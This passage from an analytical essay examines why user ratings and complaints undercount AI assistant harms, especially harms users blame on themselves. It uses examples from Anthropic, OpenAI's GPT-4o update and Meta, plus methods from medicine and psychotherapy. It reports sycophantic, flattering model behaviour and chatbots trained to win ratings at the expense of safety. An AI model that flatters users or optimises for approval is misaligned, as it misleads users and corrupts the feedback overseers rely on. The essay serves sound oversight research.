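| Signs of actual harm to the user's values | Much lower, but the detector had no confirmed cases |

Thumbs-down ratings are a poor way for developers to find the first two groups. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people rate coding help more harshly than relationship advice.

Up to about four percentage points of the difference may still be an artefact of timing. Positivity rose from about 76% in October 2024 to about 84% a year later, and the share of conversations with potential for harm also rose. The flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from the later months, when users were giving more thumbs up in general. Comparing them with the average for the whole period makes them look better than comparing them with other conversations from the same month would.

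A more basic problem is that the method for finding harm partly depended on what users felt. In the first step, the model was instructed to keep conversations where the user never pushed back, or where the user was more grateful than the help warranted. Grateful users presumably give more thumbs up, so this filter will tend to find highly rated conversations whether or not anybody was harmed. The low ratings for regretted actions have the opposite problem. The model detected these cases largely because users had come back and complained in the chat, and people who complain to Claude are probably more likely than most to click thumbs down. Someone who sent a disastrous message and regretted it without telling Claude wouldn't be in that group.

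Users may also rate such conversations more often than others. In November 2025, about 5% of rated conversations had mild potential to distort beliefs, compared with about 1.7% of the random conversations from December. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets directly because the people who rate are self-selected, but self-selection is what an audit of ratings needs to measure. One reason for the difference may be that these conversations tend to be long, which gives people more responses to rate. If users do rate them more often, the main problem with using ratings to detect this harm is that so many are positive, rather than that there are too few.

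### What the ratings reveal about self-blame

One of the machine-written summaries covers about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, and the summary lists "crying and self-blame" among the consequences.

This is evidence that some people who come to harm after following an assistant's advice blame themselves. The summary doesn't include a count, so we can't tell how many do. We also can't tell whom each person held mainly responsible. One quoted phrase, "I should have listened to my own intuition", sounds like self-blame, and another, "you made me do stupid things", blames Claude, but the same person could have said both.

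The summary also doesn't give separate ratings for users who blamed themselves. Regretful users gave low ratings on average, but that average could combine very low ratings from people who blamed Claude with ordinary ratings from people who blamed themselves. Anthropic could split the regretful cases by whom the user blamed with little extra work. This would test whether ratings miss harms that users blame on themselves more directly than anything published so far, though with so few cases the result might be inconclusive.

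Unawareness explains the high ratings from people who adopted false beliefs better than self-blame does. Sharma and colleagues note that most of these users kept their beliefs, and someone who thinks Claude showed them the truth sees no bad outcome to blame on anyone. The study is therefore good evidence that ratings can miss harm, but weak evidence that self-blame is the reason.

It would also have missed the statistics student. The researchers deliberately don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. The first step would probably have screened out correct answers to homework problems.

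### When users prefer the harmful version

OpenAI ran into the same problem when it tested the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Training for such updates scores a model's answers in several ways and makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a score based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this addition, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

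Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on metrics such as thumbs ratings and usage. These users seemed to like it. The model's behaviour felt slightly off to some of the company's expert testers, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

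The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

User feedback therefore misled OpenAI before the release and helped to correct the mistake within days of it. The most likely explanation is that people in the A/B test were reacting to their own conversations, where a little extra praise is pleasant, while people after the release could compare screenshots and see that the model was praising everyone. OpenAI doesn't break down how much of the alarm came from ratings, written comments or social media, so the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs buttons worked. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too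 much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Sycophancy can do damage that only appears later. Sharma and colleagues cite research by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), which found that talking to a sycophantic model about a real conflict with another person made participants less willing to repair the relationship. A user who loses a friend this way over the next few months may blame the friend, or in time themselves. They are unlikely to go back and change their rating of the conversation in which the assistant took their side.

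### Why reading the complaints first can backfire

When a developer has a limited number of human reviewers, having them read the thumbs-down conversations first is a mistake if users rate the harmful conversations more favorably than the rest. As an invented example, suppose users have rated a million conversations and given 80% of them a thumbs up. A particular harm occurs in 1,000 of the conversations, and users gave 85% of those a thumbs up.

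| Where the reviewers look | Conversations | Harmful ones | Harmful ones per 10,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down only | 200,000 | 150 | 7.5 |
| Random sample of all rated conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Thumbs up only | 800,000 | 850 | 10.6 |

The harm occurs in 0.075% of thumbs-down conversations but 0.1% of all rated conversations, so reviewers would find it more often by picking rated conversations at random than by reading only the thumbs-down ones. They would find it slightly more often still by reading only the thumbs-up ones.

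A simple ratio tells a developer in advance whether thumbs down will help:

concentration = share of harmful conversations with a thumbs down ÷ share of all rated conversations with a thumbs down

In the example, this ratio is 15% ÷ 20%, or 0.75. A ratio below 1 means that harmful conversations are rarer among thumbs-down conversations than in a random sample. If users had given 60% of the harmful conversations a thumbs down, the ratio would be 60% ÷ 20%, or 3, and reading the thumbs-down conversations first would make sense.

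To calculate the ratio, the developer needs more than a few dozen harmful conversations, found without relying on ratings or complaints. With 100 harmful conversations and 85% positive ratings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 92%, which includes the ordinary rate of 80%. With 300, it runs from about 81% to 89%, which just excludes it. If half of the conversations flagged as harmful are false alarms with ordinary ratings, the apparent rate falls to 82.5%, and the developer needs about four times as many flagged conversations to detect the difference.

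Anthropic's study suggests how to make such an audit more convincing. The developer should compare each flagged conversation with unflagged ones from the same month, on the same topic and with the same model. It should remove gratitude, pushback and regret from the instructions for finding harm, since these are closely related to the rating itself. It should also count how many harmful conversations received no rating, which requires sampling from all conversations, not just rated ones.

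A useful control is a harm that people readily blame on the assistant, such as a deleted folder of photographs. If deleted folders have a concentration of 4 and bad tutoring has a concentration of 0.8, then the rating buttons work, but users aren't using them to report bad tutoring. If both are near 1, the ratings may be too noisy to detect anything. In either case, the developer can't tell from the ratio why users failed to mark a harm down, because users who are unaware of a harm and users who blame themselves for it click the same buttons.

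### What training on ratings leaves behind

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to monitor them. Training a model to avoid answers that get a thumbs down should reduce the harms that users report, but it doesn't discourage the harms they don't report. If users rate the answers that cause those unreported harms above average, training on the ratings tends to make such answers more common.

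Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant causes two harms, each in 1,000 rated conversations. Users give a thumbs down to 90% of the conversations with the first harm and 15% of those with the second. The developer trains on the ratings, which eliminates nine tenths of the first harm and none of the second.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the first harm | 1,000 | 100 | −90% |
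| Conversations with the second harm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| All harmful conversations | 2,000 | 1,100 | −45% |
| Thumbs down on harmful conversations | 1,050 | 240 | −77% |

The training has reduced harm somewhat, but thumbs down have fallen much faster, so a developer who judges progress by ratings will overestimate it. There was about one thumbs down for every two harmful conversations before training, and about one for every five afterwards. Each further round of training makes a low number of complaints less informative, because the remaining harms are increasingly the ones people don't complain about.

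Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows part of this process in a real product. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its predictions to train a chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. The version that gave the predicted hearts a modest weight got 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the version that gave them a heavy weight got 28% more. But both versions got lower safety scores, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased.

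The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to offset the problem. When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot also learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". These experiments show that a chatbot can become more popular while getting worse on its developer's other measures. They don't prove that anyone was harmed, because they measured safety and helpfulness with other models rather than by what happened to users.

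Developers seldom train on raw clicks alone, and a better-designed score might avoid the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which are used to score answers during training. The company had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the model scored highest from larger and larger sets. The share of selected replies that were disempowering changed little as the sets grew.

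The preference model result is more reassuring than the thumbs data because the model didn't favour the harm, but it didn't remove it either. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Two replies both recommend eating before going back to work, but the preference model scored the one that gave orders much higher than the one that handed the decision back to the user. Reasonable people could disagree about which reply is better for someone that tired, and the automatic grader in this test was noisy. Even so, a developer can't assume that a preference model built to score general quality will filter out a harm it wasn't specifically trained to detect.

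### What feedback still does well

The rating buttons are still worth keeping because ratings are good at detecting sudden faults. The developer can compare this week's ratings with last week's, and it doesn't matter much that raters are unusual if they are unusual in the same way both weeks. Anthropic's monthly samples of about 42,900 rated conversations are large enough to estimate the positivity rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. A bad update that lowered the rate by one point would stand out, although the developer would still have to rule out a change in who was rating. OpenAI is right that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and a sharp rise in thumbs-down ratings deserves attention the same day.

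Users also notice kinds of errors that no one at the company thought to look for. A classifier detects only what its instructions describe, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when users began to object to it. Reports from annoyed or alarmed users will probably remain one of the fastest ways to discover a new problem, provided they can see the problem and don't blame themselves for it.

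Written comments can reveal some of the harms that ratings miss. A learner might click thumbs up and add, "Great explanations, I'm just hopeless at exams." A dashboard would count this as a satisfied user, but someone reading the comment would learn that the explanations had not led to a pass and that the learner blamed themselves. Developers who read only the comments that come with a thumbs down would miss it. Reading a random sample of comments on positive ratings, and looking for any mention of how things turned out, would take little effort and could give the first sign of a harm that users blame on themselves.

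## Estimating how much goes unreported, with methods from medicine

A comment like "I'm just hopeless at exams" can alert a developer to a harm, but it can't show how many people the harm has affected. Drug regulators have the same problem. Once a medicine is on sale, they learn about its side effects largely through spontaneous reporting, which records only the reactions that someone suspects and chooses to report. To estimate what is missing, medical researchers search a defined group of patients thoroughly for harms. They then calculate the under-reporting rate, which is the share of those harms that had not reached the reporting system.

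### Search first, then count the reports

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combines 37 studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. Even in the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

These rates look similar, but they imply very different numbers of people harmed:

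| Under-reporting rate | Share reported | Harms behind every 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 18% | about 560 |
| 85% | 15% | about 670 |
| 94% | 6% | about 1,670 |
| 98% | 2% | 5,000 |

If a regulator had 100 reports and knew only that its reporting system was fairly typical, the actual number of reactions could be anywhere from 560 to 5,000. Half of the results lie outside even that range.

In hospitals, researchers can search patients' records. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of 795 patients at three large American hospitals. Reviewers looked for "triggers", such as an order to stop a medicine, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. A trigger doesn't prove harm, so the reviewers investigated each one they found, and doctors checked their conclusions.

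The study compared this method with two others and found 393 adverse events in total, meaning injuries that medical care caused or contributed to. Record review found 354, an automated scan of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded 4. All three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so the average hospital may not do any better.

The reviewers didn't need anyone to have complained or accepted blame. They also didn't judge whether an injury was preventable, so an event counted even if nobody had done anything wrong. But they could find only what staff had written down, so Classen and colleagues treat their total as a minimum.

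Studies of European hospitals have found similar results. Rutberg, Risberg and Sjödahl (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, found that staff at a Swedish university hospital had reported only 6% of the adverse events that record review uncovered. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records*, searched for 498 known adverse events in the incident reports, complaints and legal claims of 14 Dutch hospitals and found 18 (3.6%). Patients in the sample were the subject of 422 reports, but only 23 concerned one of the 498 events.

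The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has made two such comparisons for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The first, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of harm events. Administrators said that staff had not seen another 61% of events as reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't reported this time. So in about seven of every ten unreported events, staff hadn't recognised that there was anything to report, and an easier form would have made little difference.

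The second is HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events, and HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%. The apparent large improvement may owe more to active searching than to increased staff reporting, because this comparison also counted events found by other means. Hospitals had found most of the captured events through record review or live monitoring of patients. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because their hospital defined harm narrowly.

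### How often injured patients complain

Patients, unlike hospital staff, have no duty to report harm, so they are a closer match for the users of an AI assistant. *Relationship between complaints and quality of care in New Zealand* (2006) links a national review of hospital records to the files of the country's health ombudsman. Of the 850 adverse events in the records, 3 (0.4%) had led to a complaint. Of the 48 that were serious and preventable, 2 (4%) had, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

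The patients who complained were also unrepresentative of those injured. The odds of a complaint were 18 times higher after a death than after a temporary injury, about 80% lower for elderly patients than for others, and about 70% lower for people in the most deprived areas. Complaints were therefore a better guide to the worst injuries than to the full range of people affected.

Population surveys give much higher rates. Crocker, Cromwell and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care*, surveyed about 10,000 people in Great Britain, and 9.7% said that the National Health Service had harmed them in the past three years, through treatment or lack of access to it. Of the people who said this, 17% had made a formal complaint and 67% had told friends or family. In northern Norway, Hotvedt and Førde (2013), in *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events*,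 found that among people who said poor care had seriously harmed them, 7% of men and 14% of women had complained in writing.

The gap between 0.4% and 17% may come mainly from whom the researchers counted. The New Zealand researchers started with injuries that reviewers had found, whether or not the patient knew about them. The British and Norwegian researchers started with people who already held the health service responsible. The British figure corresponds to the last share in the formula for expected reports, the proportion of people who report a harm after blaming the provider for it. The New Zealand figure combines all three shares.

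Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't show how many patients failed to blame the service, because the studies also differ in country, period, kinds of harm and type of complaint. But the two figures do show how a developer could underestimate unreported harm. If it asked users whether its assistant had harmed them, and 17% of those who said yes had complained, it might conclude that users reported one harm in six. That estimate would leave out the harm to the statistics student, who would answer no.

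### Not knowing how to report, and not knowing there is anything to report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals don't report side effects. "Ignorance" was a reason in 86% of the studies, and "lethargy", which includes procrastination and lack of time, in 85%. Patients give similar reasons. Many don't know they can report a reaction, some assume any medicine on the market must be safe, and others find reporting too much trouble.

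"Ignorance" here covers both people who don't know where or how to report and people who don't recognise a drug reaction, and these problems need different remedies. A leaflet with new tablets could be enough for a patient who suspects they caused her rash but has never heard of the reporting system. It won't help a patient who knows about the system but wrongly blames a new soap for his rash, unless it also makes him suspect the tablets.

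Surveys of this kind will tend to miss the second patient, because if asked why he didn't report his side effect, he will say he didn't have one. The closest reason health professionals give is that it is nearly impossible to be certain a drug caused a reaction, which appeared in 34% of the studies. But unlike the patient, a doctor who gives this reason has at least considered the drug as a possible cause.

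Other people can correct a mistaken explanation. For *What do people do in the aftermath of healthcare-related harm?* (2025), Thana, Crocker and colleagues interviewed 49 people from the British survey, including a few relatives and friends of those harmed. Many had struggled to make sense of what had happened, and realised that their care might have caused harm only after talking to family, friends or colleagues, or searching online. Isolated people seemed to find this harder. All the interviewees had eventually blamed the health service, so the study can't show how many others never did.

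### Withdrawal mistaken for returning illness

Harm from a treatment can look like the patient's own condition, as it can with antidepressants. Someone who stops taking them may become anxious and low because their body is reacting to the loss of the drug, or because the depression has returned. They will find the second explanation easy to believe because they have been depressed before, and their doctor may well agree. *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*, a systematic review, concludes that researchers and clinicians frequently misdiagnose lasting withdrawal symptoms as a relapse or a new mental disorder.

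Doctors can look for several differences, which *Deprescription of Psychotropics in Children and Adolescents* sets out:

| | Withdrawal | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start | Hours or days after the dose falls | Weeks or months later |
| Physical signs | Often dizziness, nausea or "brain zaps" | These signs are unusual |
| After restarting the drug promptly | Improvement usually within days | Improvement takes weeks |

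None of these signs is decisive. Withdrawal sometimes starts weeks late, and its most common symptoms are psychological, like those of the original illness.

A patient who blames the illness may also be right. *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* followed 103 people who had recovered from depression and gradually stopped their medication. About 29% developed withdrawal symptoms severe enough to count as a syndrome, and 35% relapsed. Both are common, so a patient could easily mistake one for the other.

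The mistake can also make the drug look better than it is. If a patient in withdrawal restarts the drug and feels well within days, she may take this as proof that she needs it. Her doctor may record a relapse followed by a successful treatment, when the drug has only relieved a problem that stopping it caused. Similarly, if the statistics student stayed on her course and found that she couldn't solve problems alone, she might decide that she needed the AI tutor more than ever, and its developer would see her as a loyal customer.

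Some patients did work out what was happening. *Experiences from consumer reports on psychiatric adverse drug reactions with antidepressant medication* describes accounts that people in Sweden sent to KILEN, a consumer association. These people often reported reactions to stopping antidepressants, although the standard reference book for Swedish doctors didn't always mention such reactions and generally called them rare when it did. A few people who blame the product can reveal a harm that most people misread, but the number of their reports is a poor guide to how many others are affected.

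Patients who mistake withdrawal for relapse blame their condition, not something they did. The statistics student's feeling is closer to guilt after a medical error. IHI, an American organisation that works to improve health care, describes patients and families who feel guilty that they didn't prevent a serious harm. It cites the physician Sigall Bell, who notes that families can come to blame themselves when, as happens at some healthcare organisations, information is withheld and they have to piece together what happened. Sub-postmasters in the Horizon case were in a similar position when the Post Office told them that nobody else was having problems.

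People who feel guilty can still blame someone else. A family may repeatedly warn a hospital about a dangerous drug, learn that staff gave it anyway, and still feel that they should have kept closer watch. They know whose mistake it was and could well complain. To find out how often guilt prevents a complaint, researchers would have to ask about both, and not all surveys do. Hotvedt and Førde let people name several parties as responsible, including doctors, other health workers and inadequate routines, but "myself" wasn't an option.

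### Capture–recapture

Thorough searches are expensive, so researchers sometimes estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch. If 12% of the second batch have marks, the first batch probably contained about 12% of the fish in the lake.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's complaint files list 60 students harmed by its AI tutor, and a student advice service knows of 100. Twelve students are on both lists.

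estimated total = people on first list × people on second list ÷ people on both

This gives 60 × 100 ÷ 12, or 500. The two lists contain 148 different students, so the developer would conclude that another 352 are on neither.

The estimate depends on three main assumptions: the developer can match people across the lists correctly, being on one list doesn't make someone more or less likely to be on the other, and everyone harmed has a similar chance of appearing on at least one of the lists. If students who complain to the company are especially likely to visit the advice service, the overlap might be 30, and the estimate would fall to 200. If students usually use only one of the two, the overlap might be 4, and the estimate would rise to 1,500.

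Self-blame breaks the third assumption. Suppose the tutor has harmed another 1,500 students who blame themselves, and so never complain to the developer or tell the advice service about the tutor. The lists still contain 60 and 100 people, with 12 on both, so the estimate is still 500, but the true total is 2,000.

The developer couldn't tell from the usual margin of error that the estimate is too low. With 12 matches, the range is roughly 300 to 900, which doesn't include 2,000. Collecting more complaints would only make the developer more confident in an estimate near 500. Adding a third list, such as posts on a forum for people with grievances against AI companies, wouldn't help if the same 1,500 students were missing from it.

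A list that doesn't depend on blame would help. If the developer found 100 harmed students using a method equally likely to find any of the 2,000, about 3 of them should also be among the 60 who complained. The formula then gives 60 × 100 ÷ 3, or 2,000, even though the complaint list is as biased as before. Three matches are too few for a reliable estimate, so the developer would need a larger search, but the calculation would no longer leave out the students who blame themselves. Researchers do essentially the same thing when they compare hospital records with voluntary reports.

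The Dutch hospital study shows that an estimate from reports alone can be far too low. Staff had reported 10 of the adverse events and patients had reported 9, including one that staff had also reported. Capture–recapture would give an estimate of 90 events, but record review had found 498. The error could be due to chance, because the estimate relies on a single match. Even if staff and patients had reported independently, at least one of the 498 events would have appeared in both sets of reports about one time in six.

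Sometimes the lists don't overlap at all. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* tested five ways of finding harm, including a patient survey, pharmacists' reports and a review of medical records. No two methods found the same event. The formula divides by the overlap, so it gives no estimate when the overlap is zero. A developer that got this result might have a very large number of unseen cases, or its methods might be finding different kinds of harm.

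### Why medicine has no multiplier to lend

The median under-reporting rate of 94% corresponds to a multiplier of about 17, but that multiplier may not apply to complaints received by an AI developer. The right multiplier varies widely even between drugs and settings, and AI harms are reported under different conditions. The drug studies largely describe systems in which trained professionals can notice a reaction and report it on the patient's behalf. A student who uses an AI tutor alone at home usually has nobody to do this. Doctors can also consult lists of known side effects, but there is no comparable list for AI tutors.

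The multiplier also depends on self-blame. In the first section's invented example, two harms each affected 10,000 people, but users sent 150 reports of the one they blamed on the AI and 15 of the one they blamed on themselves. The correct multipliers are about 67 and 667, so multiplying by 17 would give estimates of 2,550 and 255, both far below 10,000. For a harm with no reports, the estimate would be zero whatever the multiplier.

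A developer can calculate its own under-reporting rate only for a harm it has searched for independently of user reports. It should apply that rate only to similar users and the same kind of harm, and repeat the search whenever the product or how people use it changes.

### Comparing products by their reports

Instead of estimating totals, drug researchers often use reports to compare products with a reporting odds ratio, which measures whether a particular reaction makes up an unusually large part of the reports about a drug. Under-reporting can still distort this comparison. In *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) worked out when it does.

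They distinguished four kinds of under-reporting. People may report too little of everything, too little about a particular drug, or too little about a particular reaction. These three kinds cancel out in the odds ratio. People may also be especially unlikely to report a particular reaction to a particular drug, and this fourth kind does not cancel out. For example, chemotherapy often causes hair loss, but patients and doctors rarely report it because they accept it as part of treatment. Terbinafine, an antifungal drug that people often take for unsightly nails, rarely causes hair loss, but people report it relatively often when it does.

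Self-blame can cause this fourth kind of under-reporting when users blame themselves more with one product than with another. Suppose two AI tutors, A and B, each cause 1,000 cases of poor learning and 1,000 cases of lost work. The numbers of reports are invented.

| | Reports of poor learning | Reports of lost work | Poor learning per report of lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
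| Tutor B, if its users report everything twice as often | 20 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Tutor B, if its users blame themselves less for poor learning | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |

In the second row, B has twice as many reports as A, but the ratio correctly shows that poor learning is no more common relative to lost work. In the third row, B's ratio is five times A's, even though both tutors do the same damage. A regulator can't tell from the reports alone whether B teaches worse or has users who blame themselves less.

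This problem can make the less candid developer look safer. If tutor A tells students that their results depend entirely on their own effort, while tutor B warns them that reading solutions can give a false sense of progress, B may get more reports because its users better understand what went wrong. The mix of users also affects how many reports a product gets. In New Zealand, elderly patients were much less likely to complain than others, and if the same is true of AI users, an assistant popular with older people will look safer than it is. Comparing two versions of one product is less likely to mislead if its users and what the company tells them have stayed the same.

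### What happens when hospitals encourage reporting

Hospitals have also tried to raise the reporting rate. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Teaching health professionals about reporting, and giving them a reminder card and a report form, roughly tripled the number of drug reaction reports (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 5.9 times), though the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to a standard discharge form roughly doubled reports. The evidence was too weak to tell whether other approaches worked, including financial incentives and a link to the report form in patients' electronic records.

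Tripling reports would be a large improvement, but a system that had been receiving reports of 6% of reactions would still miss 82%. The improvement may not last, either. García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the effect of training on reporting fades over time, and recommend repeating the training.

Training may still help more than a better report button, because it can teach people to recognise reactions they would otherwise attribute to something else. Reports of unexpected reactions rose nearly fivefold after training in the studies that counted them. An AI developer could similarly teach students, or perhaps their teachers, how using an AI tutor can lead to fluent homework but poor exam results.

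The studies in the Cochrane review, however, tested only health professionals, and none counted false reports. False reports would matter a great deal for an AI tutor, because some students who learned to suspect it would have failed anyway, and their reports would look the same as those from students it had harmed. To tell whether the extra reports reflected real harm, the developer would need to compare how students who used the tutor did in their exams with how they would have done without it.

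## Tracking outcomes instead of waiting for complaints

Someone has to measure how students are doing before anyone can compare their results with how they would have done otherwise. Psychotherapy researchers have worked on a similar problem since about 2001. They give clients the same short questionnaire repeatedly during treatment and look for deterioration, which means a worsening in scores, whatever the cause.

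Therapy is more like using an AI assistant than hospital care is, because the help consists of conversation and the client does much of the work. When therapy fails, everyone involved can therefore easily conclude that the client didn't try hard enough. Lambert and Shimokawa estimate in *Collecting Client Feedback* that 5% to 10% of adults in clinical trials leave therapy worse off than they started, though some of them would have got worse without it.

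### Why therapists can't wait for complaints

Many therapy clients hide their dissatisfaction. Blanchard and Farber surveyed 547 clients online, and 72.6% said they had lied to their therapist about the therapy. Common lies included pretending to like the therapist's comments and that the therapy was working. Clients often said they wanted to be polite or to avoid upsetting the therapist. A therapist who relied on what these clients said in sessions would have been badly misinformed. People may feel less need to be polite to software, so these figures probably don't carry over to AI assistants.

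Other clients don't complain because they think they are the problem. In *Risk factors for negative experiences during psychotherapy*, Hardy, Bishop-Edwards and colleagues (2017) surveyed 185 patients and 304 therapists about a therapy that had been unhelpful or harmful, and interviewed 20 people from each group. One patient felt there was "something very wrong with me" for not responding to treatment as expected. Another vomited, shook and couldn't work, but had waited eighteen months for the therapy and assumed the staff "must know what they're doing". Some therapists attributed a patient's passivity to a lack of motivation.

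Patients and therapists both told Hardy and colleagues that they hadn't raised their concerns with each other. Some patients recognised the effect of the therapy only much later, or after trying a different one. The researchers recruited people who already considered a therapy unhelpful or harmful, so the study can't show how many others still blame themselves.

Therapists are also poor at spotting deterioration. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared therapists' predictions with predictions based on a questionnaire. The therapists knew that about 8% of clients at their clinic deteriorated, but they predicted that only 3 of the 550 clients in the study would. Forty did, and according to *Enhancing treatment outcome of patients at risk of treatment failure*, the therapists had identified only one of them. Rules based on the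 questionnaire scores flagged all 40, and 85% of them by the third session.

Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2009), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, studied therapists' notes at an American university's counselling centre where clients filled in a questionnaire before each session. They read the notes from 70 sessions at which a client's score was clearly worse than at the start of therapy. Only 15 notes (21%) mentioned any deterioration, and 2 described an improvement. In a further 41 cases, the score had worsened by at least twice the usual threshold since the previous session, but still only 13 notes (32%) mentioned it.

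A therapist may notice a decline without recording it, so these percentages are probably too low. The centre already had the scores, but therapists were responsible for entering them, often after the session, and no system warned them when a score got worse. A developer could make the same mistake by collecting outcome data that nobody looks at.

### How the question changes the answer

Researchers can also ask clients directly whether therapy harmed them. *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment* (Crawford, Thana and colleagues, 2016) reports that 763 of 14,587 respondents in England and Wales (5.2%) agreed that they had experienced "lasting bad effects from the treatment", and a further 7.7% were unsure. *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions* (McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues, 2021) reports that 14.1% of 662 respondents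 agreed with the same statement after finishing therapy in specialist services, which treat more severe or complex problems. Both surveys had response rates below 20%, so both figures are uncertain.

Surveys that list specific negative effects find much higher rates. In a German telephone survey of 244 current and former patients, 83% reported at least one effect from a list of 20, and 57% attributed at least one to their treatment. These aren't rates of serious harm, since the most common effect, the resurfacing of unpleasant memories, can be a normal part of therapy. But a list reminds people of experiences they wouldn't have thought of as "lasting bad effects".

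Even with a list, the patient decides what caused each effect. Someone who concludes she is beyond help could report feeling hopeless but say the therapy did not contribute to it. Repeated measurement avoids this problem because it records any increase in her hopelessness, whatever she thinks caused it.

The 5.2% who reported lasting bad effects are not necessarily the same people as the 5% to 10% who deteriorate on questionnaires, so the first figure doesn't confirm the second. A client who gets worse and blames himself is counted only in the questionnaire figure. If a client's anxiety improves but he still feels humiliated by something the therapist said, he might be counted only among those reporting lasting bad effects.

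### How routine outcome monitoring works

Therapists call this repeated measurement routine outcome monitoring. One of the best-studied systems uses the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), which Lambert and colleagues developed. As Lambert and Shimokawa describe it, the system works in five steps:

1. Before the first session, the client answers 45 questions about symptoms, relationships, and how they are coping with work or study. A higher total means more distress.
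2. The client answers the same questions again before later sessions.
3. Software compares the new score with an expected course, which it calculates from earlier clients who started with similar levels of distress.
4. If the client is doing much worse than expected, the therapist gets an alarm.
5. The therapist looks for the reason. The client can answer 40 further questions about matters such as the relationship with the therapist, motivation and social support, and a decision tree suggests what to try next.

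Lambert and Shimokawa give the example of a first-year university student who came to therapy because she was anxious about her poor marks. Her outcome scores worsened as her wedding approached, which set off an alarm. The therapist had thought that she depended on him too much, but her answers to the extra questions suggested that she lacked social support, and he discovered that her parents disapproved of the man she was marrying. He began helping her improve her relationship with them, and her scores eventually recovered.

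Any questionnaire score varies a little by chance, so researchers count a client as deteriorated only if the change is larger than measurement error would normally produce:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The standard error of measurement is the typical error in a single score. The √2 is there because both scores contain error, and 1.96 sets the usual 95% limit. If single scores are typically off by 5 points, the smallest reliable change is about 14 points, which is the threshold for the OQ-45.

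### Whether alarms prevent deterioration

Lambert and Shimokawa summarise six studies of the OQ system. The table shows what happened to clients whose scores triggered an alarm, or would have triggered one if the system had been switched on.

| Who received the information | Clients who deteriorated | Clients who clearly improved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 22% |
| The therapist | 9% | 38% |
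| The therapist and the client | 15% | 45% |
| The therapist, with the extra questions and decision tree | 6% | 53% |

Alarms appear to cut deterioration by more than half, but there are several reasons for caution. Lambert helped to develop the system and took part in most of the studies. Two of the six studies didn't assign clients at random. The percentages cover only people who completed treatment. This particularly favours the last group, because its clients had to stay long enough for the therapist to use the extra tools.

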